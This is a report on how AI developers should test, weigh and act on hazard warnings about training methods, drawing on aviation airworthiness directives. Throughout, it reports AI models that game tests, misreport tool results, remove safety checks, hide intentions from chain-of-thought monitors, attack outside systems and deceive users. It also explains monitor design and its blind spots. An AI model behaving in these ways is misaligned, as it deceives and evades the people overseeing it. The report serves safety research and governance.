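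Golechha and colleagues also had to repair the tests, because the original grading worked well for Claude but marked gibberish or confusion from smaller models as misaligned. A developer that borrows a test should read some of the flagged answers before it trusts the score. For most models, Golechha and colleagues chose by hand which saved version to test, picking one from just after cheating peaked. That is reasonable, but a developer should make that choice in advance.

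Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, got a clearer result from a simpler experiment. They gave Meta's Llama-3.3-70B 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that an honest solution would fail. As a control they used a version with the loopholes closed, and they ran each condition four or five times. Wider misbehaviour rose as the models began to cheat, but not in runs that never learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny also found that telling a model during training that cheating was acceptable prevented the wider misbehaviour, while Golechha and colleagues saw no clear benefit from doing so.

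OpenAI has two relevant results of its own. In June 2025 Wang and colleagues tested a version of o3-mini that had learned to cheat on about 80% of programming tasks. It scored 0% on their main test of misalignment. But on other tests it was more likely than a control to claim results from tools it couldn't use, and to remove safety checks when they got in the way of a goal. In March 2026 OpenAI reported running two of Anthropic's tests on models from the training of o3 and finding no misaligned behaviour. Successful cheating had been very rare in that training, so this result is weak evidence about models that learn to cheat often.

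These experiments make it likely that reward hacking can cause wider misbehaviour, but they also show that it does not always do so. Nobody has yet worked out which models are susceptible. A developer that receives the warning can therefore accept it as true without knowing whether it applies to its own models, and can find out only by testing them.

### What a failed reproduction shows

How far a negative result should reassure a developer depends on the test's sensitivity. Let *p* be the developer's estimate, before the experiment, of the chance that it has the problem, and let *s* be the sensitivity. If the test never gives a false alarm, the chance that remains after a negative result is:

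*p*(1 − *s*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)]

Suppose *p*, the chance that the developer has the problem, is 0.2, and the sensitivity is 0.8. The chance that the developer has the problem and misses it is 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. The chance that it doesn't have the problem and correctly finds none is 0.8. If the developer finds no problem, the chance that it still has one is therefore 0.04 ÷ 0.84, or about 5%. With a sensitivity of 0.5, that chance is about 11%.

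| Sensitivity of the test | Chance remaining if it was 20% | Chance remaining if it was 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1% | 5% |
| 0.8 | 5% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 33% |
| 0.2 | 17% | 44% |

A negative result from a test with a sensitivity of 0.2 barely lowers the probability that the hazard is real, yet a company could still announce that it had "found no evidence" of the hazard. The developer should therefore report the test's sensitivity along with the result, and weigh the remaining probability of the hazard against the drawbacks of a restriction.

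The developer can estimate its test's sensitivity by running it on models known to have the fault. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* that other researchers can use to try their detection methods. The model exploits errors in its reward system and conceals this. Golechha and colleagues did something similar when they fine-tuned one of their models on insecure code, as Betley's group had. Its average misalignment score rose by only about 4 percentage points. If a well-established hazard has so small an effect on a model, a small or missing effect from a new hazard should give little reassurance.

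More training runs also help. If the effect shows up in half the runs of an affected model, one run has a sensitivity of 0.5 and four runs have about 0.94. Four negative runs would then reduce a 20% chance that the model is affected to about 1.5%. But extra runs don't help if the test questions can't reveal the harm. If there is a 30% chance of that, sensitivity can't exceed 0.7 however many runs the developer does, and the remaining chance that the model is affected can't fall below about 7%.

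A positive result is less convincing if the experiment often gives false alarms. If the experiment detects a real hazard 80% of the time and has a false alarm rate of 5%, a positive result raises the probability that the hazard is real from 20% to 80%. That is easily enough to justify a restriction, but the developer should repeat the experiment before permanently giving up a useful technique.

### Why Redwood was largely reassured about OpenAI

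Redwood Research's review of OpenAI's accidental grading of its models' reasoning shows how to judge a negative result when the test may have missed a real effect. OpenAI had investigated whether the accident made the models harder to monitor and concluded that a substantial effect was unlikely. Redwood mostly agreed, writing that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about the affected models.

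OpenAI relied on two main findings. Access to the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the graders' scores. The models' monitorability score, which measures how well a monitor can judge a model's behaviour from its reasoning, also stayed fairly constant over the affected training. OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and again saw no effect on the monitorability score, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

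Redwood accepted that these findings ruled out a large effect, but both tests could have missed a small one. Graders that can't see the reasoning might disagree about 3% of the time just because their instructions differ slightly. That variation would hide an effect on 1% of scores.

Redwood gave an example of a small effect that would matter. Suppose a model mentions a desire for power in 0.1% of the episodes that the faulty grader scored, and the grader penalizes it only in those episodes. Since that grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's episodes, the penalty would affect 15 episodes per million. The model could learn to stop mentioning the desire, and its monitorability score would stay the same because nothing else in its reasoning had changed. OpenAI staff told Redwood that they thought this unlikely but couldn't share their reasons.

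The training may have been so large that even fifteen in a million samples exceeded the total in most published experiments on the subject. OpenAI keeps the amount of training secret for commercial reasons, so Redwood couldn't check. OpenAI had also run experiments that deliberately penalised reasoning, and all but one of them affected more samples than the accident had in any released model. Redwood found these experiments convincing for the traits OpenAI had measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. But it thought rare admissions of bad intentions might respond differently to training, and asked for experiments on those.

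Redwood estimated a roughly 3% chance that the accident had taught the models to leave out such admissions. Even then, it expected that the reasoning would probably reveal an attempt to do damage. The greater loss would be evidence, because researchers might never learn that the models had bad aims, and later models might inherit the habit of leaving out such admissions.

A negative test result can nearly rule out a large effect while barely changing the chance of a small one. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the chance of a large effect is 15% and the chance of a small but important one is 5%. The test detects 95% of large effects and 10% of small ones. After a negative result, the chance of a large effect is under 1%, but the chance of a small one is still about 5%. Repeating the test would hardly help, so the developer needs one designed to detect small effects.

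Redwood also considered how far its conclusion rested on trust in OpenAI. It thought the evidence looked good if readers assume that whatever OpenAI left out would support its case, but "absolutely not convincing" if they assume that OpenAI chose the evidence to persuade them.

### Objections to reproducing a hazard

Reproduction can become an excuse for delay, because a research team can always think of one more experiment. The developer should therefore set a date for the decision before it starts, and should not delay precautions until it has the result. Some precautions need no reproduction. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning with collective rewards, cites Anthropic's finding about reward hacking and describes how the developers checked their training tasks before and throughout training. They made 305 fixes across 114 collections of code. Several of the faulty tasks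 came from public sets that other developers can also use. One set revealed the names of hidden tests, and another left the correct solution in the project's history. Such repairs are worth making whether or not cheating leads to anything worse, since a model learns little from a task when it can look up the answer.

Another objection is that the developer creates the hazard it fears. For most training hazards, using a small model limits the danger. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) notes that other researchers have produced emergent misalignment in models with only 0.5 billion parameters, which are too weak to do much harm. More capable models give more relevant results but carry more risk. If a hazard appears only in a developer's most capable models and involves something like hacking or escaping control, the developer may do better to accept the warning and change its method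 without fully reproducing the hazard. Capability also matters when deciding what to publish. Golechha and colleagues released their trained models so that others could check the work, which is reasonable for small models but would be reckless for a powerful one.

The hardest objection to answer is that the developer evaluates its own work. It chooses the test, knows which result would be convenient and decides what to publish. OpenAI's research on emergent misalignment shows that a company can report bad news about its own models, but outsiders can't tell how often companies withhold it. Independent groups can repeat an experiment on public models, as the AI Security Institute did, but that won't show whether a private model has the hazard.

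Outside review helps. Redwood's questions led OpenAI to add the most important missing facts to its report before publication. Review would be stronger if the developer told the reviewer, in confidence, the amount of training, the figure Redwood most needed. It would also be stronger if the reviewer could add its own test after the developer had finished training the models, so that the developer couldn't prepare for it.

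## How aviation orders repairs across a fleet

A developer that finds a hazard in one model has to correct it in every model that shares it. Aviation authorities handle the equivalent problem with airworthiness directives, legally binding orders to inspect, repair, restrict or ground aircraft that share an unsafe condition.

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues airworthiness directives under rules known as Part 39, which cover aircraft, engines, propellers and other equipment. According to eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives*, the FAA issues a directive when an unsafe condition exists in a product and is "likely to exist or develop in other products of the same type design". The type design is the approved design to which a manufacturer builds every aircraft of a model. Unlike a mechanic's mistake in fitting a part to one aircraft, a fault in the part's design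 could affect every aircraft that carries it, and the FAA can act without waiting for a second failure.

An airline that ignores a directive breaks the law again each time it flies the aircraft. In Europe, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issues directives. EU rules forbid operating an aircraft that doesn't comply with the directives that apply to it, unless EASA or the country of registration allows an exception.

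### What a directive contains

EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) concerns a fault in a flight-control computer on Airbus's A320 family. It is four pages long and has all the usual parts of a directive.

The applicability section lists the models, with all their serial numbers. EASA then divides these aircraft by configuration. Group 1 aircraft had the suspect version of the computer on November 29, 2025, and need the repair. The other aircraft don't need the repair, but their operators must not convert them to the suspect configuration.

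A directive still applies even if the owner has modified the aircraft in the affected area. Under American rules, an owner whose modification interferes with the required work must ask the FAA to approve another solution. The request should include specific steps to deal with the danger, unless the owner can show that the modification removed it.

EASA requires operators to replace or modify the computer and prohibits them from reinstalling the suspect version. It also gives them seven days to amend the flight manual.

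The compliance time is the deadline for operators to make the repair. For the computer it was "before next flight", although an airline could fly the aircraft up to three times without passengers to reach a place that could do the work. Less urgent directives can allow years.

An alternative method of compliance is a different way of making the aircraft safe. Anyone may propose one, or a different deadline, to the FAA, but may use it only after the responsible FAA manager approves it. This lets an airline with an unusual aircraft find a workable repair without deciding for itself that the repair is good enough.

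The manufacturer usually writes the technical instructions, and the directive makes them compulsory. If the two conflict, operators must follow the directive.

### Emergency directives and other countries

If an American product has a fault, an internal FAA panel called the Corrective Action Review Board first decides whether the fault is unsafe and needs a directive. According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives (ADs)*, the agency then typically publishes a proposal before the final rule. This lets airlines and manufacturers point out mistakes.

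In an emergency, the FAA issues a directive without first asking for public comment. US law allows an agency to do so if it has good cause, such as an immediate danger to passengers. The FAA sends the directive straight to the owners and operators it knows of, and the directive binds each of them on receipt. According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), the agency sent out the emergency directive for the Airbus computer on November 28, 2025, published it on January 5, 2026, and accepted comments until February 19.

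EASA similarly issued its own emergency directive on November 28, consulted on a new version the next April and issued it in July. The new version kept the original requirements, defined the faulty computer more clearly and allowed more kinds of replacement. So an authority can act on a rough description of the problem and refine it later.

A directive has force only within the jurisdiction of the authority that issued it. International rules therefore make the country or region that oversees an aircraft's design, called the state of design, responsible for the safety of that design worldwide. For Airbus, that authority is EASA, which notifies its counterparts elsewhere. The FAA adopted EASA's emergency directive the day it came out, mostly by requiring American operators to comply with the European text. It made a few changes, such as leaving out an A320 variant it had never certified. The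 FAA can also depart from a foreign authority's decision if it disagrees.

### How risk determines the deadline

The FAA estimates how many people a fault is likely to kill, then uses that figure to decide how long a repair can take. The FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook* explains the method in a draft that would replace a 2011 edition. The agency released it for comment in March 2025, according to MARPA's *FAA Publishes Risk Assessment Guidance for Public Comment* (2025). For a fault that strikes at a steady rate, the calculation is:

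Expected deaths = *F* × *U* × *N* × *T* × *P* × *R* × *E*

*F* is the number of failures per flight hour, *U* is the hours each aircraft flies per day, *N* is the number of aircraft and *T* is the number of days. Their product is the expected number of failures. *P* is the chance that a failure leads to an accident, *R* is the share of people aboard who die in that kind of accident, and *E* is the number of people aboard.

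The FAA compares the results with these guidelines:

| What the FAA estimates | Guideline | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths over the fleet's remaining life if nobody acts | 3 | A higher figure suggests a safety issue |
| One person's risk of death per flight hour if nobody acts | 1 in 10 million | A higher figure suggests a safety issue |
| Deaths before operators complete the repair | 3, or 1 if the aim is to prevent a second catastrophic accident | The repair should not take long enough to exceed this |
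| One person's risk of death per flight hour during that period | 1 in 1 million | Above this, consider urgent action |
| One person's risk of death per flight hour during that period | 1 in 100,000 | Above this, carry no passengers for any length of time |

For aircraft with fewer than 150 people aboard, the FAA leaves out *E* and uses a limit of 0.02 instead of three deaths. The two limits are equivalent at 150 people, since 0.02 × 150 is 3. Without this adjustment, small aircraft could crash more often than large ones before the FAA required repairs.

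One of the handbook's examples is an invented 74-seat aircraft whose entertainment system has short-circuited nine times in 8.64 million flight hours, once burning through its metal case. An engineer assumes that one in 20 such burn-throughs would start an uncontrollable fire, and that nine in ten of those fires would end in a crash. This makes *P* about 0.005. Over the fleet's remaining 33 years the risk is 0.03, above the 0.02 limit, so the fault needs a directive. The manufacturer wants a year to prepare the repair and two more for airlines to carry it out. The risk during those three years is only 0.003, so the schedule is acceptable.

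The engineer finds the longest acceptable repair time by dividing the risk limit by the risk that builds up each day. If failures are twice as frequent, the available time halves. The FAA treats the answer as a maximum and wants the repair done as soon as reasonably practical.

The calculation for the whole fleet can make a dangerous aircraft look acceptable if few people fly in it. In another example, 53 cargo aircraft have cracks in their wings and carry about four people each. The fleet limit would allow 782 days for repairs, but the risk to each person is about 1.9 in a million per flight hour, above the level at which the FAA would consider urgent action for a passenger aircraft. The handbook therefore suggests considering an immediate order to inspect the wings.

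These results depend on estimates that may be badly wrong. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) found that the FAA's guidance did not explain how decision-makers should account for uncertainty in the figures. It also reported that the agency had only one recognised expert in the method. The draft handbook now recommends repeating uncertain calculations with high and low values, particularly for how reliably people will respond. But it advises against deliberately cautious estimates, because these could divert resources from more serious problems. In the case of the Boeing 737 MAX, much depended on a single estimate.

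### The Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air flight 610, a 737 MAX, crashed in Indonesia on October 29, 2018. A faulty sensor had indicated that the nose was too high, and a program called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down in response. MCAS could act on data from a single sensor, and Boeing had not told pilots that the program existed.

Boeing sent airlines a bulletin on November 6, and the FAA issued an emergency directive the next day. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, both referred pilots to an existing procedure for switching off the electric motor that adjusts the aircraft's tail, and neither mentioned MCAS. The FAA had already decided that the permanent solution was a design change, but the aircraft kept flying in the meantime. In late November a Boeing official told American Airlines pilots that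 the new software might take about six weeks.

The instruction relied on pilots to protect against a software fault. The FAA assumed in its guidance that they would recognise and react to this kind of failure within four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds, long enough to lose a real aircraft. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about the test.

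On December 3 the FAA estimated that, even with the emergency directive in force, there would be more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths if nobody repaired MCAS. The estimate covered a projected fleet of 4,800 aircraft over 30 years and assumed that only one pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly.

The forecast implied a low risk in the short term, even though its 30-year total seems an overwhelming case for grounding the aircraft. Fifteen crashes among 4,800 aircraft over 30 years is one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years of service. For the 387 aircraft in service by March 2019, that is about a 4% chance of a crash in a year, and about 1% in the 14 weeks after the FAA made its estimate. These figures are rough because the fleet would have taken years to reach 4,800. The low short-term risk helps to explain why officials thought they could wait for new software, which they expected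 by July.

The FAA's draft guideline sets a limit of one expected death when the aim is to prevent a second catastrophe. That limit would have supported the opposite conclusion. By the same rough arithmetic, 387 aircraft would have caused about eight expected deaths a year and reached the limit in seven weeks, around late January.

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on March 10, 2019, killing all 157 people aboard. According to the House Transportation Committee's (2019) summary, the Ethiopian authorities' preliminary report found that MCAS had again responded to a bad sensor. This time the crew had cut off the electric motor, as the checklist in the emergency directive required, but the aircraft still crashed.

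The FAA had probably underestimated the risk, although events with a 1% chance do sometimes happen. If one pilot in ten would have failed to respond correctly, the chance of a crash in those 14 weeks would have been about 10%. The Week's *FAA overruled engineers to let Boeing 737 Max keep flying, report alleges* reports that after the second crash, FAA engineers suggested there was a 25% chance of another accident within 60 days. Officials set the estimate aside because managers had not reviewed it and it lacked detailed flight data.

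By March 12, authorities in China, Britain, France, Germany, Australia and elsewhere had grounded the Boeing 737 MAX. That evening the FAA said it still saw no basis for doing so. It grounded the aircraft the next day, after Boeing showed it that the two flights that crashed had followed similar paths and that a part from the wreckage was in a position that allows MCAS to operate. The grounding lasted 20 months and cost Boeing more than $20 billion, according to 2LT's *Some US FAA staff said Boeing 737 MAX should be grounded*. The FAA lifted it in November 2020, after Boeing had changed the software and pilot training.

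In the FAA's defense, investigators had not finished their work on the first crash, and airlines rely on pilots to handle many kinds of failure. HSToday reports that the Transportation Department's inspector general later found that the agency had broadly followed its own procedures for assessing risk. But those procedures lacked good data on how pilots react to unexpected emergencies, so following them did little to correct the least reliable number in the risk calculation.

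Boeing also delivered nearly 150 more MAX aircraft between the two crashes, each of which added to the danger. In 2026, the inspector general raised a related concern about a different fault, which can let smoke from a MAX engine into the cockpit. AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue* reports a warning that a permanent repair will take more work as Boeing builds more of the aircraft.

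### The Airbus A320 family

The Airbus case began on October 30, 2025, when a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancun to Newark descended for several seconds without any command from the crew, according to Scramble's *EASA issues EAD for A320-family*. The autopilot corrected the descent, and the rest of the flight was normal.

Airbus's analysis found that intense solar radiation could corrupt data that the flight controls need. Airbus suspected one version of the elevator aileron computer, which helps control the aircraft's pitch and roll. EASA warned that in the worst case, a sudden movement of the tail surfaces could put more stress on the aircraft than its structure can bear. The evidence was preliminary, and EASA called the computer only a "possible contributing factor". Even so, on November 28, which was 29 days after the incident, Airbus, EASA and the FAA all told airlines to act.

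According to ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s*, about 6,000 aircraft needed the change. Airlines had until the end of the next day to make it. After that, an aircraft with the suspect computer could not carry passengers until it was repaired, however long that took.

ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* describes the repair for most of the aircraft as essentially the reversal of a recent software update, which took a few hours at most and could be done between flights. Some older aircraft needed new hardware. Airlines faced some disruption, but the authorities never grounded the whole type, because aircraft with a sound computer could keep flying.

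Configuration records limited the disruption. The FAA counted 2,007 aircraft of these models on the US register and estimated that only about 550 had the affected configuration. It estimated that the work would take three hours and cost $255 per aircraft, excluding parts.

EASA and the FAA were stricter after an Airbus briefly lost altitude than the FAA had been after a fatal 737 MAX crash. Part of the reason is that Airbus already had an older software version that worked, while Boeing had to write and test new software. A short deadline therefore kept each Airbus out of service for a few hours, but would have grounded the 737 MAX for months. That explains the FAA's reluctance, but the lack of a quick repair did not make the 737 MAX any safer.

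### How far the comparison with AI holds

Aviation authorities can specify exactly what needs repair because they approve each design and operators keep records of what they have installed. EASA could identify the suspect Airbus computer by two part numbers. A training method has no part number, and two developers that use the same method will have written different code for it. A warning that graders should not read a model's chain of thought therefore can't list the affected models, so each developer has to use its training records to work out which of its models are affected.

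Most directives deal with copies of one company's design, whereas a shared AI technique is used by several companies. The nearest equivalent in aviation is a component that several manufacturers install. EASA invites reports of similar faults in products that its Airbus directive does not cover, including aircraft with the same or similar components, but it would need a separate directive to order repairs on another manufacturer's aircraft.

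AI also has no equivalent of the state of design, an authority whose finding about a product leads other countries to act, sometimes on the same day. A government that learns of a dangerous training method may have power over developers in its own territory, but no established system extends its decision to developers elsewhere.

An AI developer that runs a model on its own servers is both manufacturer and operator. It can change or withdraw the model for every customer within hours, while repairing a fleet can require access to thousands of aircraft. If the developer has published the weights, however, other people can keep running their copies, and it may not know who they are, whereas an aviation authority has a register of aircraft.

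Going back to an earlier version is also less dependable for an AI developer than it was for Airbus, whose older flight-control software was a known alternative without the suspected fault. An older AI model may have come from the same faulty training, or may lack safeguards added later, so the developer needs to test it for the hazard before treating it as the safe choice.

A developer can't simply borrow the FAA's formula for deadlines, because it rarely knows how often a fault will cause harm. But it does know how heavily people use the model, and that alone can show how little time it has. If a model carries out 2 million tasks a day and a fault causes a serious accident once in 20 million tasks, the developer should expect an accident every ten days. To keep the expected number below 0.1, it has one day to act. Even that may be too long, since the formula is based on a steady rate of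 failure. If someone publishes a prompt that triggers the fault, thousands of people could use it within hours.

Developers can issue internal orders modeled on a directive. Each order should cover every model trained with the suspect method, including fine-tuned versions, unless someone shows that later training removed the hazard. It should set a deadline and forbid teams from restoring the old code. If a team prefers another remedy, someone outside the team should have to approve it first.

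The 737 MAX is a reason to be wary of temporary measures that depend on people noticing a problem in time. A developer might warn customers to check a model's work, or ask employees to approve its riskier actions. Before relying on either measure, the developer should test how often ordinary users and reviewers catch the fault when they are busy and don't expect it.

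## Restricting, pausing, repairing and resuming

A developer has to decide what to do with a suspect technique while it searches its records and runs tests. An interim restriction limits training, use or release until the developer knows more. It can be as mild as watching a model more closely or as severe as withdrawing it from every customer.

### The range of restrictions

| Measure | What it protects against | What it leaves open |
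|---|---|---|
| More monitoring | Harm that develops slowly enough for someone to step in | Fast harm, and behaviour the monitor can't recognise |
| Limits on some uses or customers | Misuse, and failures in the riskiest work | Misbehaviour by the model in the work that continues |
| A halt to the suspect training method | New models acquiring the fault | Every model the method has already affected |
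| A delayed release | Harm through customers' use | Use inside the company |
| Withdrawal of a released model | Harm through the developer's own service | Internal use, and copies that other people hold |

Monitoring lets work continue, but it uses computing power and may be too slow to stop an attack. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the system the company introduced after its models attacked Hugging Face. Simple detectors check a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding a concern. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A model that can break into a system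 in ten minutes could still do so before anyone stopped it. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

Monitoring is also a poor choice if the suspected fault removes the signs a monitor would look for. For example, if the warning is that training may have taught a model to leave its plans out of its chain of thought, a monitor that reads only the chain of thought gives almost no protection.

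Restricting who can use a model works best against misuse. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations and kept its strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers. Careful customers are less likely to use a model for crime, but they can't prevent it from deceiving them.

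Delaying a model's release does not limit its use inside the company. The models that attacked Hugging Face were being tested at the time, so keeping them from customers would not have prevented the attack. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on dangerous capabilities, requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the "Critical" level, whether or not the company plans to release it. A developer that delays a release should also limit what its own staff and automated systems can do with the model, especially if they use it more during the delay.

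A developer also cannot fully withdraw a model once it has published the weights, because it cannot recall the copies. Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch* reports that OpenAI gave this reason in 2025 when it postponed an open-weight model for further safety tests. While a warning is still under investigation, a developer may reasonably keep offering a model on its own servers, where it can withdraw the model within hours, but refuse to publish the weights.

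### Weighing a restriction against its cost

The evidence changes during an investigation, so the developer should compare costs and benefits week by week. It should restrict the technique while it tests if

*p* × *L* × *e* > *c*

Here *p* is the probability the developer assigns to the hazard applying to its own models. *L* is the expected harm per week if the hazard applies, *e* is the share of that harm the restriction would remove, and *c* is the restriction's weekly cost. *L* and *c* need the same unit, such as thousands of dollars.

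Suppose *p* is 0.2 and *L* is 50. Confining the model to closely supervised work would remove 80% of the harm, preventing an average of 0.2 × 50 × 0.8 = 8 a week. It would cost 3 a week, so it is worth doing. A full pause would remove all the harm, preventing an average of 0.2 × 50 = 10 a week, but it is not worth doing because it would cost 12 a week.

An option can pass this test without being the best one. If *p* rose to 0.5, the full pause would prevent 25 a week for a cost of 12, a net gain of 13, while the milder restriction would prevent 20 for a cost of 3, a net gain of 17. The pause removes only another fifth of the harm and costs 9 more, so with these numbers it is better only if *p* is above 0.9. A developer with several options should calculate the net gain from each and choose the option with the largest.

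The formula also gives the value of *p* at which to lift the restriction. In the example, the benefit equals the cost when *p* is 3 ÷ (50 × 0.8), or 0.075. A negative test result lowers *p*, and the more sensitive the test, the more it lowers it. If *p* starts at 0.2, a single negative result is enough when the test's sensitivity is above about 0.68, but the restriction should stay if the test is less sensitive than that.

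The comparison should include any initial work needed to impose a restriction. If that work amounts to 20 in the example, the net gain of 5 a week takes four weeks to make up for it. If a developer has already built a way to switch off certain features or customers, restricting a model can be worthwhile even during a short investigation. The estimate of *L* should also include damage that appears later. For example, if a training run continues with a suspect grader, the developer may have to discard that model and others that learned from it.

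### Where the calculation fails

The formula compares averages, which makes sense when people can recover from the losses, but it gives little guidance about a catastrophe. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a hazard applies, and a restriction that costs 3 a week would remove 80% of the harm. If the expected harm when the hazard applies is 1,000 a week, the restriction prevents an average of 0.8 a week and fails the test. If that harm is 1 million a week, the restriction prevents an average of 800 and passes. Nobody can estimate the harm from a model escaping human control accurately enough to choose between those figures.

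A temporary restriction can also be lifted later, while some harms can't be undone. For hazards that could cause irreversible harm, the developer should decide in advance the highest probability it will accept and restrict the technique above that level, whatever the drawbacks. The FAA's draft guidance similarly rules out passenger flights above a fixed risk to each person. Someone could abuse such a limit by inventing a remote catastrophe for any technique, so it should apply only to hazards supported by some evidence or a plausible mechanism.

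The calculation also goes wrong if the developer counts only its own losses. Suppose the company would bear a tenth of the harm, through lawsuits and lost sales, and outsiders would bear the rest. Counting only its own share, the developer would use 5 for *L*, find that the restriction prevents 0.8 a week, and reject a measure that actually prevents 8. It should include everyone's harm in *L*, and it should include in *c* the losses of customers who depend on the model, which a company is also likely to underestimate.

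The people who choose the numbers may want a particular answer. In the example, lowering *p* from 0.2 to 0.07 reverses the decision. A team about to launch a product could do that without lying, by choosing the optimistic end of a plausible range. The team and someone outside it should therefore estimate *p* and *L* independently, and record their figures before anyone calculates the result. If the two sets of figures lead to different decisions and the restriction is easy to reverse, the developer should impose it while gathering better evidence.

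### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

The most drastic restriction of 2026 followed an outside report. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, together with Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model with fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then found a way around the safeguards against using Fable 5 for hacking. In response to their prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

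The US government learned of the report and on June 12 barred foreign nationals from using either model, effective immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, adds that the ban would also have covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Other developers can avoid having to suspend a model for everyone by building controls in advance that let them restrict access for only some customers.

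Anthropic did not choose to withdraw the models. Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern, and described the vulnerabilities as minor and already known.

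Anthropic later tested eight other models, including its smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and three from rivals (OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7), and found that every one could produce the same demonstration. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 prevented very little harm of the reported kind, because an attacker could have used another model. In the formula, *e* would be close to zero. Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in reaching this conclusion, but others can easily check the claim because most of those models were publicly available. The government may also have worried that the same method would unlock more dangerous abilities, which Anthropic's comparison doesn't address.

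On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations, more than 100 according to Bove. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30, and customers regained access the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter to block the reported technique.

### Restrictions that developers chose themselves

OpenAI's restrictions that summer followed its own incident and tests. Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, it stopped frontier models in its research systems from running wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then examined each type of work before letting it resume. Later it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On August 18 its largest planned training run was still on hold, and many uses of Astra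 were waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI moved safety research first, which was sensible because a general pause would otherwise delay the work needed to end it.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI decided to slow Astra's development when it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI acted before it knew the answer, as the EMA did with COX-2 painkillers. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that further tests had put the model at that level. OpenAI began releasing it two days later with stronger safeguards.

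On September 28 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what users asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October, and the concerns came from internal testing (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

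| Restriction in 2026 | What led to it | Was there an outside warning? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withdraws Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June) | Amazon's report, then a government order | Yes, but about Anthropic's own product |
| Anthropic stops its cybersecurity evaluations (July) | OpenAI's disclosure, then signs of a similar problem in Anthropic's records | Yes, about a practice the two companies shared |
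| OpenAI pauses some research and training (July and August) | The Hugging Face attack and internal tests | No, the attack was by its own models |
| OpenAI slows the release of GPT-6 Astra (August) | Internal tests of its hacking ability | No |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Internal tests of its behaviour | No |

Only Anthropic's halt in July followed a rival's warning about a shared practice, and even then the company stopped its tests after finding evidence in its own transcripts. These cases show that developers will accept costly delays when the evidence comes from their own models, but they give much less reason to expect a developer to restrict a profitable technique because another company found a problem with it.

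### Why pausing alone may achieve little

A developer that pauses alone bears all the losses, while its rivals may continue using the same technique. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to control them, but it withdrew the promise in February 2026. Axios reports that the company argued in its revised policy that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of a related OpenAI clause, which let the company adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protections.

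Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both sides would be better off if both held back, but each gains by going ahead whatever the other does, so both go ahead.

The cost formula shows how this affects a single decision. Suppose that 8 of the full pause's weekly cost of 12 comes from customers who leave for rivals with the same fault, and that half the harm moves with them. Then *e* is 0.5, and the pause prevents 5 units of harm a week instead of 10. If every developer paused, these customers would have nowhere to go. Each pause would then cost 4 a week and prevent 10, so it would easily be worthwhile.

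This argument is much weaker when the harm comes from a developer's own systems. If a company's models are attacking outsiders from its test environment, stopping the tests protects those outsiders whatever its competitors do. The argument also applies less strongly to giving up one technique for a few weeks than to halting all development indefinitely. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and still released GPT-6 Astra less than a month after announcing that it would slow down.

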